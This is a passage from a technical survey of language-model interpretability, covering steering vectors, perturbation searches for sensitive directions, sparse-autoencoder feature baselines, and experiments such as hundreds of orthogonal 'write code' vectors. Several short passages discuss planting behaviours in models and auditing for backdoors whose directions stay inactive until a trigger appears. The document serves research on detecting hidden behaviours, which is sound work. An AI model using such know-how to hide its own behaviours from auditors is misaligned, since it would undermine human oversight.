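where $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $J$ is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the token scores $z$, and $\nabla_z^2 \mathcal{L}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those scores. For this loss, the expression is $\alpha^2$ times the average of the matrix $G$ that measures how much a small perturbation changes the model's predictions. Its top eigenvectors, the "sharp" directions, are therefore close to what an unsupervised search would return if it measured its effect on next-token predictions.

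Azizi and colleagues steered with only the part of each CAA vector that lies in the 15 sharpest directions. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with four behaviours and three layers per model. In all 36 combinations, this steering favoured the opposite of the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs. The sharp part made up only 1–5% of a CAA vector's squared length, and removing it improved open-ended text in all 25 cases they tested. They suggest that the later layers amplify these directions very differently from one input to the next.

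The reversal is less uniform than "36 out of 36" suggests, because 53% is close to an even split. As Azizi and colleagues write it, the score compares the probabilities of the target token and its opposite after steering, so a model that gave the opposite token a higher probability both before and after steering would count as reversed. They also looked only at behaviours chosen in advance. A sharp direction that is useless for controlling sentiment could still have a consistent effect on something nobody measured, and an unsupervised search is meant to find such effects.

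This seems to conflict with Ayyub and Strand, who found that sensitive directions steer better than CAA. But their vectors maximise the change at an intermediate layer, and in the earlier two-topic experiment the experimenter kept the best of 12 for each method. Azizi and colleagues instead used all 15 sharp directions together, in the same proportions as in the CAA vector. Some sensitive directions may steer a behaviour well even if a mixture of them does not. The search would then produce candidates, each of which needs its own test on new inputs.

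### Fluency and coverage

A vector is of little use if it makes the text worse, but the 2024 experiments did not measure text quality. Mack and Turner read samples instead and left measures of fluency and diversity for later. They proposed using such measures to choose settings, so that people would read only the outputs that best combined the two. For DCTs, they again relied on their impression that the best vectors did not make the text less fluent. The later benchmarks don't show whether this is true, since a vector can shift the first token of a multiple-choice answer in the right direction and still spoil a longer text.

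Coverage is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the behaviours a model could show. Planting behaviours can provide a known list, but two blatant phrases and one subtle error are too few to estimate what share of behaviours a search finds. In a larger test, researchers could plant dozens of behaviours of varying subtlety and give the model to auditors who haven't been told what was planted. The test should also include models with nothing planted, to measure how often auditors raise a false alarm.

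The method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population could give a rough figure for coverage. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if one search found 20 distinct behaviours and an independent search found 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total would be $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$. This assumes that all behaviours are equally easy to find. If both searches tend to find the same conspicuous ones, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low, leaving out subtle behaviours like the planted arithmetic error.

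## How much sparse-autoencoder features move later layers

The unsupervised search starts from sensitive directions, in the hope that they are features. Researchers have also started from directions found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and measured how much perturbing the activations along each one changes the model's later activations or predictions. If the network computes with SAE features, these perturbations should have a larger effect than perturbations of the same length in other directions.

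### The sensitive-direction experiment

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, ran the experiment on GPT-2 small as follows.

1. Run the model on a passage of web text and record the activation $x$ at layer 6, halfway up the model.
2. Choose a direction $d$ of length 1, such as the dictionary direction of one SAE feature. They picked features at random from those that were inactive in the current passage but active elsewhere.
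3. Replace $x$ with $x + \alpha d$ at every token position.
4. Measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the perturbed next-token predictions.
5. Repeat for lengths $\alpha$ from 0 to 101, and average each result over about 2 million tokens.
6. Do the same with baseline directions and compare the curves.

At this layer, two real activations are about 82 apart on average, so the longest perturbations are larger than the typical distance between the activations of two unrelated tokens.

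A KL curve starts out flat even if every layer between the perturbation and the final activations is linear, because the divergence grows with the square of the change in the final activations when that change is small. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, saw step-like KL curves even when they perturbed the activations just before the model converts them into predictions, where no layers are left to produce a plateau. They therefore measured plateaus by the Euclidean change in the final layer. KL is still a reasonable way to compare perturbations of the same length in two directions.

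### Why the baseline decides the result

The simplest baseline is an isotropic random direction, which is equally likely to point anywhere. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a trained model probably responds most to the directions along which they vary most. SAE directions will tend to lie along these too, since SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations. A feature could therefore change later layers more than an isotropic random direction does, even if it has no more effect than other directions along which activations vary a lot.

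For small perturbations, the divergence is about $\tfrac12\alpha^2\, d^\top G d$, where $G$ is the matrix from the section on Jacobians that measures effects on the predictions. Averaging over isotropic directions in $n$ dimensions gives the left-hand expression below. Averaging over random directions with the covariance $\Sigma$ of real activations gives roughly the right-hand one:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(G)}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(G\Sigma)}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)} .$$

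In an invented example with 1,000 dimensions, variance and sensitivity are both 9 in 100 of the dimensions and both 1 in the rest. The average sensitivity is 1.8 for isotropic directions and 5 for covariance-matched ones. A feature within the 100 sensitive dimensions scores 9, which is five times the isotropic baseline but only 1.8 times the matched one. Every other direction within those 100 dimensions also scores 9, so the score doesn't distinguish the feature from them.

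Lee and Heimersheim compared five kinds of direction. Here $r$ is a real activation from another passage, and $c$ is an artificial activation drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

| Name | Direction | Subtracts the original activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Any direction, with equal probability | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | $c - x$ | Yes |
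| Covariance-matched mixture | $c_1 - c_2$ | No |
| Real difference | $r - x$ | Yes |
| Real mixture | $r_1 - r_2$ | No |

Heimersheim and Mendel had used the two differences in their work on activation plateaus. Moving from $x$ towards a target removes part of $x$. If the target is 80 away, a perturbation of length 40 leaves only half of the original activation, so it weakens every existing feature as well as adding new ones. Adding an SAE feature doesn't weaken the existing features, so comparing the two perturbations is unfair.

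Both differences changed the predictions more than the corresponding mixtures did, so the subtraction mattered. Covariance-matched mixtures had a larger effect than isotropic directions and almost the same effect as real mixtures.

Lee and Heimersheim conclude that subtracting $x$ probably influenced the earlier finding that the model is more sensitive to real directions than to random ones. Subtraction can't fully explain that finding, because both the real and the random directions subtracted $x$. It may matter that the real difference, unlike a mixture, leads to an activation the model could have produced.

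In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey describes an experiment that also suggests removing a feature affects a model differently from strengthening it. He trained an SAE on a four-layer transformer and changed one active feature at a time, either zeroing or doubling it. Both changes move the activation the same distance in opposite directions, but zeroing the feature did much more damage. Lindsey also found that changing features influenced the model more than several control perturbations of equal size. He warns that isotropic noise is a weak control and presents the results as preliminary.

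The mixtures have a further advantage as baselines. If activations are sums of features, then

$$r_1 - r_2 \approx \sum_i \big[f_i(r_1) - f_i(r_2)\big]\, d_i ,$$

so a real mixture is a blend of feature directions, some of them with a negative sign. An SAE feature that only equals this baseline could still be a real feature. The tie would mean that the model is no more sensitive to that feature than to a blend of many.

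### Reconstruction errors

Lee and Heimersheim used the new baselines to re-examine Wes Gurnee's March 2024 claim that SAE reconstruction errors are pathological. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured the KL divergence. He then did the same with isotropically random points, each as far from the original activation as its reconstruction was. The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random points, depending on the layer.

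Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for the gap. SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but shortening the originals by the same amount had almost no effect. The gap also remained when he replaced the activation at only one token, so errors building up over the passage didn't cause it.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) gives more recent evidence that an activation's length matters little. Swapping the directions of two random tokens' activations in Qwen3-8B changed the predictions 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping their lengths. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because swapping directions between unrelated tokens usually moves the activations much further.

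Gurnee suggested that isotropic noise might be a bad baseline, and a rough calculation shows that this could explain the extra divergence caused by SAE errors. Suppose the model responds equally to $k$ of its 768 dimensions and ignores the rest, and that SAE errors lie entirely within those $k$. An isotropic perturbation of the same length has, on average, only $k/768$ of its squared length there. For small perturbations, SAE errors would then cause $768/k$ times as much divergence as isotropic noise. A ratio of 2.2 requires $k \approx 350$, and a ratio of 4.5 requires $k \approx 170$.

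Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment and confirmed the gap between reconstructions and isotropic noise. However, perturbing by the same distance along either kind of mixture caused about as much divergence as the reconstructions did. The match was close at layer 6 for SAEs of almost every sparsity, but varied considerably at other layers. The reconstruction errors therefore no longer look abnormally harmful on average, though nobody has explained the differences between layers.

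*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of an SAE's error vector and over 90% of the vector's norm, so the errors aren't random. Because of this linear dependence, the errors probably share some of the activations' covariance, which would help explain why covariance-matched noise imitates their effect better than isotropic noise does. Systematic SAE errors can still be no more damaging than other realistic perturbations of the same size.

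### Sparser dictionaries and end-to-end training

In Lee and Heimersheim's main experiment, SAE features from every dictionary changed the predictions more than isotropic directions did. Some features had a larger effect than covariance-matched mixtures and others had a smaller one, depending on the dictionary.

Features from sparser dictionaries, those with a lower $L_0$ (the average number of features active at once), consistently changed the predictions more. This could mean that sparser dictionaries get closer to the network's real features. In the blog version of the paper, Lee gives a less interesting explanation, that these features may align better with the directions of highest variance. Training a dictionary to use only a few features per activation strongly favors covering those directions first. Comparing each feature with random directions along which real activations vary as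 much as they do along the feature could separate the two explanations.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to keep the model's predictions the same when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, rather than to reconstruct the activation itself. They are still trained to use few active features. One version is also trained to match the activations of later layers, because otherwise the SAE could preserve the predictions through a different computation in those layers.

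Among dictionaries with an $L_0$ of about 30, the plain end-to-end features had the smallest effect on the output, even though they were trained on it. Features from the version that also matches later layers had less effect than ordinary ones when perturbations were short, and the difference shrank as the perturbations grew. Equal $L_0$ may not be a fair basis for comparison, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same $L_0$.

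Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end features are spread more evenly over all directions, including ones that real activations rarely use. The effect of the reconstruction errors fits this idea. Moving along the error of an end-to-end SAE hardly changed the predictions up to a length of about 50, but beyond that the divergence rose sharply. Training seems to have pushed the errors into directions that have little effect on the model's output until the perturbation is long enough.

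The experiment also fixes the length of the perturbation, so it measures a feature's effect per unit of length. The perturbation search maximises this quantity, but the end-to-end training objective doesn't favour making it large. In use, a feature's contribution depends on both its direction and its activation strength, so a feature with half the effect per unit of length can have the same total effect by being twice as active.

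All these comparisons use averages. The advantage of mixtures over isotropic directions was less clear in some individual curves that Lee and Heimersheim examined. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) extends the comparison with random directions to newer models (Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). It reports that feature directions damaged performance on unrelated tasks, whereas random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount did not. The size of the perturbation therefore can't explain the damage, but showing that the features themselves are responsible would require a baseline with the covariance of real activations.

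### Sums of features

Even if individual features are right, an activation may be more than their sum. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this by building synthetic activations from SAE features and checking whether GPT-2 small responds to them as it does to real ones. They replaced the active features of a real activation in three ways, keeping the activation strengths the same.

- With random features.
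- With features that are active about equally often.
- With features chosen to reproduce the cosine similarities between the strongest original feature and the others. The new strongest feature also had to be active about as often as the old one.

They then moved from a real activation near the start of the network towards each kind of target and recorded the step at which the final layer changed fastest. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of these steps and the one for real targets, so 0 means the two are identical.

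| Target | Mean step of fastest change | KS, steps of equal length | KS, steps of 1% of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Features with matched similarities | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Features with matched frequencies | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Random features | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Covariance-matched random activation | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

With steps of equal length, the targets with matched similarities came closest to real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that the geometric relations between features matter and that real activations are not just a "bag" of features.

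But the distances to the targets also differed, and a more distant target delays the change. When each step covered 1% of the distance, the advantage of matching similarities disappeared, and the random features came slightly closer to real activations by the KS statistic. A more robust result is that all three sums of features resembled real activations better than covariance-matched random points did. SAE features therefore seem to contain some information about the model that the covariance does not.

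Giglemiani and colleagues got a different result in the second test, where they started at each kind of activation, moved towards a random point, and measured how far they had to go before the final layer changed by a fixed amount. Real activations had the flattest plateaus around them. Synthetic activations with matched similarities had plateaus no flatter than those around covariance-matched random points, and synthetic activations with matched frequencies had less flat ones. The SAE's reconstruction error explained little of the difference.

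Synthetic activations therefore resemble real ones when used as the target of a perturbation, but they aren't robust to small perturbations in the same way. They may lack combinations of features that normally occur together, which the construction method wasn't designed to reproduce. Steering experiments avoid part of this problem because they add a single vector to a real activation instead of building the whole activation from scratch. The experiments on synthetic activations also cover only one layer of one small model.

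### Choosing features by their effect

Steering with a feature can have a different effect than the text that activates it would suggest. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* labelled some features as AI self-disclaimers, based on the text that activated them most. Steering with these features instead produced a contemplative voice in Qwen and a collective "we" in Gemma.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) uses an input score and an output score to separate features that detect patterns in the input from features that affect the output. Both scores use the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to list the tokens the feature directly promotes. The input score is high when these tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score is high when they match the feature's effect on the generated text. In Gemma 2 models, features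 with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses only the model's weights to flag features whose promoted tokens have a coherent meaning. Removing a flagged feature typically changed the logit of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for an unflagged feature from the same layer. The test favours the flagged features because it uses the token they promote most. The two features in each pair had dictionary directions of similar length, but they may not have been equally active before removal.

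A feature's statistical association with an answer is a poor guide to the effect of steering along that feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected the directions with the largest coefficients for predicting an answer's log-probability, then steered slightly along each one. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effects. Across the four sets of results, 21% to 50% of the coefficients had the wrong sign, where 50% is chance level.

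A local measure of sensitivity works far better. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tested the estimate $\tfrac12 \delta^\top G\,\delta$ on 303 removals of SAE features in Pythia-410M, where $\delta$ is the change in activations that a removal causes. The estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence. The feature's activation strength alone gave 0.896, so much of the variation came from how active each feature was. The same expression that can score a feature also defines the most sensitive directions for a perturbation search that measures changes in the model's predictions.

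A feature's effect on the next-token prediction is only part of what it does. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) removes features at one position in Gemma 2 and measures the KL divergence at each later position. It distinguishes features that affect the immediate prediction from "pre-cached" ones that mainly prepare for later tokens. Lee and Heimersheim's experiment is less likely to miss pre-cached features because they perturb every position, so each prediction includes the effects of perturbations at earlier positions.

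### The two routes compared

SAEs and the perturbation search reward different properties.

| | Ordinary SAE | Perturbation search |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Rebuild activations accurately from few features | Cause the largest downstream change at a given length |
| Data | A large collection of text | One prompt, or a few |
| Directions inactive in the data | No reward for learning them | Can find them |
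| Size of the collection | Often many times the number of dimensions | At most the number of dimensions, if the vectors are orthogonal |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well without preserving the model's behaviour. Suppose that 95% of the variance in the activations lies along one direction that later layers barely use. An SAE that reconstructs only this direction explains 95% of the variance but loses nearly everything later layers use. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, describes a milder version of this problem, in which SAEs explained more of the variance in larger models but preserved behaviour less well.

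The difference in data is large. The SAEs for the language model Phi-3 Mini in *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* were trained on about 150 million tokens. A feature active on one token in 100 million would appear only once or twice in that data, and Mack and Turner expect an SAE to miss such rare directions. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, they regard SAEs and the search as complementary. SAEs would catalogue features broadly, and the search would look for those that matter in a few high-stakes tasks. They base this argument on the methods' objectives and did not measure how many of their vectors an SAE would miss.

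Some proposals combine the objectives. In *Circuits Updates*, Olah, Templeton and colleagues suggest adding two terms to the SAE loss:

$$\alpha \sum_i \big| f_i\,(d_i \cdot g)\big| \;+\; \beta\,\big|(a - \hat a)\cdot g\big| .$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $\hat a$ is its reconstruction, and $g$ is the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to $a$. The left-hand term encourages only a few features to affect that loss at once, and the right-hand term penalises reconstruction errors that would change it. In a quick trial on a one-layer transformer, the resulting features seemed about as good as ordinary ones, though Olah and colleagues do not consider this conclusive. Both this training loss and end-to-end training account for downstream effects, but they use only activations that occur in the data, so neither rewards a direction for the effect it would have if something activated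 it.

There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of how far the directions from the two routes overlap. The closest attempt is an informal one in *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*. The researchers trained MELBO vectors on Phi-3 Mini with one multiplication question, using layer 10 as the source and layer 20 as the target. For one vector, which made replies begin with an asterisk, they took the target-layer activations, subtracted the average for the other vectors, and approximated the result with two SAE features. Steering with one of the features did nothing interesting, and the other turned instructions into arithmetic problems.

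On Gemma 2B, a combination of 16 features preserved the verbose style of one MELBO vector, but the prompt contained a formatting error. The researchers could not accurately reconstruct any other vector, with or without the error, and they call the results weak. The failed reconstructions could mean that the sparse autoencoders lack the relevant features, that each MELBO vector blends many features, or that the vectors don't correspond to features at all.

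A proper comparison would need its own baselines. If the 24,576 directions of a GPT-2 small dictionary were spread at random, the closest one to any given vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with it. Covariance-matched vectors would probably have a higher cosine with their nearest dictionary direction, because dictionary directions tend to have high variance. A low cosine wouldn't rule out similar downstream effects, since hundreds of orthogonal source-layer vectors can have nearly the same effect on later layers. The comparison would therefore have to match the two sets' downstream changes as well as their directions.

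## Does a large downstream effect show that a direction is important?

Treating the directions found by a perturbation search as features requires a further assumption. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* states it as the principle that a vector "must be important" if it changes downstream activations unusually much for its length, because the large change is evidence that later computations use it. Mack and Turner apply this principle even to directions that are meaningful only on inputs unlike the training data. They proposed it to explain why their method might work at all, and did not test it extensively.

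In late 2024 they replaced it with the principle that the effects of important features persist through many layers, while those of less important ones soon fade. The new version also treats the particular change at the target layer as meaningful, not only its size, which is the assumption behind the shallow-circuit model. Mack acknowledges that this assumes more about the network than the original did, but he thinks the extra assumption is worth making because it explains why the vectors tend to have one clear meaning and led to faster algorithms.

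### The steps of the argument

The original argument has roughly four steps.

1. Trained networks damp most small perturbations.
2. If a direction has an unusually large effect for its length, later layers respond to it differently from most directions.
3. They respond this way because training gave them a use for the direction.
4. A direction that the network has a use for stands for something a person could recognise.

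The evidence for damping is fairly good, since random vectors have little effect and language models have activation plateaus. Whether a large effect shows that a direction is important depends on how one measures the effect. In Gemma-4-31B, the directions that most changed the final activations barely steered the model, because its last normalisation step shrinks those changes. Every layer in a transformer like this normalises its input, which could also shrink a large change at an intermediate target layer before later layers use it.

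The claim that training gave the network a use for the direction is harder to defend. Every network has a most sensitive direction, so "unusually large" needs a comparison. Take $L$ wide square matrices of independent Gaussian random numbers and multiply them together. The ratio between the product's largest singular value and its root-mean-square singular value is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L}} .$$

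This ratio is 2 for one matrix, 3.1 for three and 5.3 for ten. So even ten random layers, which compute nothing useful, have a direction with more than five times the typical effect. These figures don't carry over to transformers, because residual connections and nonlinear steps change the calculation. But they show that a high ratio isn't enough to establish that a direction is important, and that a randomly initialised copy of the same model would be a useful control. Mack and Turner suggest also testing whether the method works better on networks trained with more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) or more noise in the activations.

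The best evidence that the directions mean something is the text the model produces. The search objective contains no information about Minecraft, so when a vector makes a model answer questions as if they were about Minecraft, the behaviour has to come from the model. One commenter on the original post contrasted this with optimising an input until a model outputs a chosen fact. That can succeed even in a randomly initialised network, so it shows little about what the network has learned. The perturbation search doesn't aim at any particular output, which makes a coherent result harder to dismiss. The planted phrases that Mack and Turner recovered are stronger evidence than the Minecraft answers, because they knew that training had put those behaviours there.

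There is also contrary evidence. In 2026, researchers subtracted the activations of pairs of contrasting prompts to get directions such as male to female or Python to Haskell. Perturbing along these directions had a much stronger effect than perturbing by the same amount along SAE features or random directions, and the results were similar in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Directions with a known meaning therefore tend to have large effects. But the principle depends on the converse, that directions with large effects tend to have a meaning, which doesn't follow. If, for example, 90 of a model's 100 meaningful directions and 200 of its 10,000 meaningless ones had large effects, only 90 of the 290 directions with large effects, or 31%, would be meaningful.

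The revised principle also has problems. The residual stream carries any added vector forward, so a persistent effect is informative only if it comes from the layers' response to the vector. A shallow network can also predict the output of a deep computation well while describing the computation wrongly. Researchers showed this by fitting cross-layer transcoders, which are related to DCTs but learn from ordinary activations, to a toy network that computes a known logical function. The transcoders could represent a circuit with several dependent steps as a sum of one-step circuits. A DCT might do the same even if it predicts the downstream change accurately.

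### Sufficiency, necessity and ordinary use

People who call a direction important can mean at least three different things.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Adding the direction changes behaviour (sufficiency) | Steer with it |
| Removing the direction changes behaviour (necessity) | Directional ablation |
| The network uses the direction on ordinary inputs | Check when real activations contain it, and whether changing it by a realistic amount matters |

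A large downstream effect is mainly evidence that changing the activations along a direction is sufficient to change what the network does. Suppose a network writes code whenever $a + b > 1$, where $a$ and $b$ are the components of its activations along two orthogonal directions. On ordinary text, $a$ varies but $b$ is always zero. Adding 2 along the second direction makes the network write code, but removing that direction has no effect on ordinary text because $b$ is already zero. The network may respond to $b$ only as a by-product of how it uses $a$.

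One reader of Mack and Turner's first post argued that vectors outside the range of normal activations may show how a network could be made to work rather than how it does work. The reader compared this to the difference between the code a program actually runs and the code it would run if someone altered its state. Mack and Turner accept the distinction, since they only want to know what a perturbation can elicit.

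This position is reasonable for an audit. A backdoor's direction may be inactive on every input the auditor has and become active only when the trigger appears. Requiring ordinary use would then rule out the vector the auditor is looking for. But an auditor also wants to know whether the model would ever show the behaviour without the perturbation, and steering alone isn't enough to determine that.

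Removal can mislead too. The same reader gave an example with three orthogonal unit directions. Suppose the activations are $x\,b + y\,c$, where $b$ is large but has no effect on the output, $c$ is small and does have one, and a third direction $d$ is absent. Removing the direction $(b-d)/\sqrt2$ leaves

$$\tfrac{x}{2}\,b + \tfrac{x}{2}\,d + y\,c .$$

If $x$ is 10, the ablation adds a component of 5 along $d$ where there was none. If later layers respond to $d$, the behaviour changes, and the removed direction looks necessary even though the model never relied on it.

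The claim that the model uses the direction in ordinary operation is the least tested of the three. One easy check is to take the dot product between a steering vector and the activations on a large collection of text, then read the passages with the highest values. The arithmetic vectors from Power Steering passed a small test of this kind. Another proposal is to optimise a prompt until it has the same effect as the vector, then check whether a person might plausibly write it. If so, the model can reach that state without steering. A search that finds only strange prompts is less conclusive, partly because users and attackers also write strange prompts.

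### Hundreds of directions that make a model write code

*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024) gives the most striking result on whether a large downstream effect is sufficient to show that a direction is important. Jacob G-W started from a single MELBO vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python, then searched for orthogonal vectors that had the same effect.

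1. Add the original vector at layer 8 and record the activations at layer 16, averaged over the token positions.
2. Start a new vector at layer 8 and use gradient descent to make its averaged layer-16 activations match the recorded ones.
3. After every step, remove any component of the new vector that lies along the original or along any vector already found.
4. Save the result and repeat.

The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually orthogonal. The procedure generated 1,558 before the remaining vectors shrank towards zero. Most of those up to the 800s made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in another language. This behaviour also appeared with other kinds of prompt. As a control, Jacob G-W measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token predictions under each new vector and under the original. The divergence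 stayed close to zero until about the 700th vector and then became erratic.

If every direction that passed such a test were a separate feature, this small model would have more than 800 features for writing code. However, the new vectors had lengths of around 20, while the original had a length of 7. When Jacob G-W shortened some of the new ones to 7, the model gave its normal reply, so a MELBO search at that length would not have returned them. The principle is about effect relative to length, and by that standard the original vector is still special. The experiment does show that steering consistently on new prompts isn't enough to identify a feature.

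One explanation is that all the vectors contain a bit of the same "true" direction. If $c_i$ is the cosine between that direction and the $i$-th of a set of mutually orthogonal vectors, then

$$\sum_i c_i^2 \le 1 .$$

So if 800 vectors have equal cosines with the direction, each cosine can be at most $1/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.035$. At length 20, each vector then has a component of at most 0.71 along the direction. At length 7, the original vector would need a cosine of only about 0.1 to have the same component, so the explanation is at least possible.

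It also predicts that if a component of 0.71 were enough to make the model write code, about 5% of random vectors of length 20 should do so, since in 2,048 dimensions such a vector typically has a component of about 0.44 along any given direction. No one seems to have published a count. One reader compared effects at layer 16 and found that the code vectors led to nearly parallel activations, whereas random vectors led to quite different ones. But the optimiser had been matching the layer-16 activations, so the code vectors' agreement comes partly from the optimisation.

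Averaging the vectors gives a more informative test. If every vector has a component of 0.71 along the true direction, their average has the same component and less of everything else, so it should still make the model write code. But the average of the first 20 vectors produced only the model's normal reply. Another reader pointed out that the average of $n$ orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length $20/\sqrt n$, which is about 4.5 for 20 vectors. When Jacob G-W scaled the averages back up, they did produce code. So the total length of the perturbation matters as well as its component along one direction.

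Activation plateaus could explain this. A perturbation may have to be long to leave the plateau around the normal reply, after which a small shared component decides where the model ends up. Another possibility is that the model responds to a whole subspace of directions, for example as

$$\Delta(\theta) \approx \lVert P\theta \rVert^2\, u,$$

where $P$ projects onto hundreds of dimensions and $u$ is a single direction at the target layer. Any vector of length 20 in the subspace then has an effect of 400. Shortening it to 7 reduces this to 49, averaging 20 of them reduces it to 20, and rescaling the average restores it to 400. Reversing the vectors would help decide between these explanations. In the quadratic model $-\theta$ has the same effect as $\theta$, but a shared component would point the wrong way after the reversal.

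Jacob G-W considered two explanations and was not convinced by either. The first is that the model might keep redundant directions for a common feature such as code. Code has to combine with many other features, so having several orthogonal directions would let the model use whichever interferes least. Vectors for two less common behaviours, speaking as an alien species and setting science problems, had fewer close duplicates, which supports this explanation. But he noticed this only after seeing the results, and 800 directions seemed far more than redundancy would require.

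The other explanation is that the long vectors are adversarial, pushing the model into states it would never normally enter. He argues against this by noting that the vectors work on different prompts and that some behaviours have many more duplicates than others. Neither fact rules out this explanation, because adversarial perturbations can work on many inputs and may be easier to find for some outputs than for others. To test whether the model ordinarily uses any of the vectors, he suggested checking whether they appear in its residual stream when it writes code normally.

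### One main direction or many

For a different behaviour, Mack and Turner found that many DCT directions worked when added, and that adding their average worked no better than adding the best of them. They also found that removing single directions had little effect, while removing the average had more.

Part of this pattern can arise in a simple linear system. Suppose a later layer adds up the components along five orthogonal directions and acts if the total exceeds 3. An ordinary input has a component of 1 along each direction, so the total is 5. Removing one direction leaves 4, and the layer still acts. Removing the average direction takes away all five components, so the total falls to 0 and the layer does not act. However, in this example, adding the average direction also has a much larger effect than adding a single direction. A vector of length 2 along one of the five directions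 adds 2 to the total, while a vector of the same length along their average adds $2\sqrt5 \approx 4.5$. Mack and Turner did not see such an advantage.

The possible readings make different predictions.

| Reading | Adding the average | Removing the average | On ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies of one direction | Works better than any copy | Large effect | Only the shared direction is active |
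| One main direction and several secondary ones | Need not beat the best single one | Large effect if the average lies near the main one | The main direction is active |
| Feature splitting | Blends several variants of the behaviour | Partial effect | Different directions are active in different contexts |
| Off-distribution effects | No clear prediction | Little effect | None is active |

Mack and Turner prefer the interpretation in which the model uses one main direction on ordinary inputs, so removing it matters, while the secondary directions can produce the same behaviour when added. The result for the average is evidence against the noisy-copies interpretation, provided that their score is accurate and the noise in each copy is independent. They describe the evidence as suggestive and don't consider the question settled.

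Feature splitting usually means that a broad feature divides into narrower ones that are recognisably different, as when a feature for code divides into features for different programming languages. Mack and Turner raise the possibility that a model also has several directions for the same concept with no interpretable difference between them. It is hard to tell these two cases apart by reading steered text, because a real difference may be too subtle to notice in a few samples.

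Mack and Turner had trouble orthogonalising the output directions, which made them suspect that many source-layer directions lead to only a few at the target layer. In one trained DCT, though, the output directions for a single behaviour were on average less similar to one another than the input directions were.

### Adversarial directions in image classifiers

A direction can have a large and consistent effect without meaning anything to a person. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018) showed this in *Art of Singular Vectors and Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They took the Jacobian $J$ of a hidden layer of an image classifier with respect to the image and solved

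$$\text{maximise } \lVert Jv \rVert_q \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert v \rVert_p = 1 .$$

With $p = q = 2$, the solution is the top right singular vector. The image experiments mainly limited the largest change to any pixel ($p = \infty$). Apart from how it measures length, this method is the linear version of the perturbation search, with the image as the source layer.

The solutions were patterns of noise. A single pattern, computed from 64 images, made a classifier mislabel more than 60% of 50,000 images. The patterns also worked to some extent on other networks. So they had a large downstream effect and generalised well to new inputs, but someone looking at one would not recognise a feature.

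One reply is that the network does use such patterns, even though people can't see what they mean. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered training images slightly so that a classifier assigned them to the wrong class, labelled them with that wrong class, and trained a new classifier on the result. The new classifier did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The small alterations must therefore have contained information that helps to predict the class, so on this view the direction is useful to the classifier.

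But in a published response, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fool one network and don't transfer to others. A new classifier trained on them learns nothing about ordinary images. This kind of sensitivity seems to be an accident of one network's weights. We can't tell from a large effect alone which kind of direction we have found.

Defenders of the search can also argue that disruption is easier to recognise in a language model than in a classifier. A classifier always names one of its classes, so any disruption can look like a definite answer. A language model can produce gibberish, and often does when a perturbation is too large. If it instead writes several fluent paragraphs on a new theme, disruption alone is a less plausible explanation. Ramesh and colleagues also used the same calculation to find recognisable directions in image generators, such as the angle of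 a face. Training teaches a generator to turn any typical input vector into a realistic image, which may be why small steps have sensible results there. The later layers of a language model, however, have learned to handle only the activations that earlier layers produce, so there is no similar reason to expect sensible results from steps in arbitrary directions.

### Massive activations

A network can also depend on activations that have very little to do with the text's content. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, usually at a few token positions. Early MLPs write these values, which cause other tokens to attend to those positions, known as attention sinks. The values can be nearly the same for every input, yet removing the weights that create them can severely damage a model.

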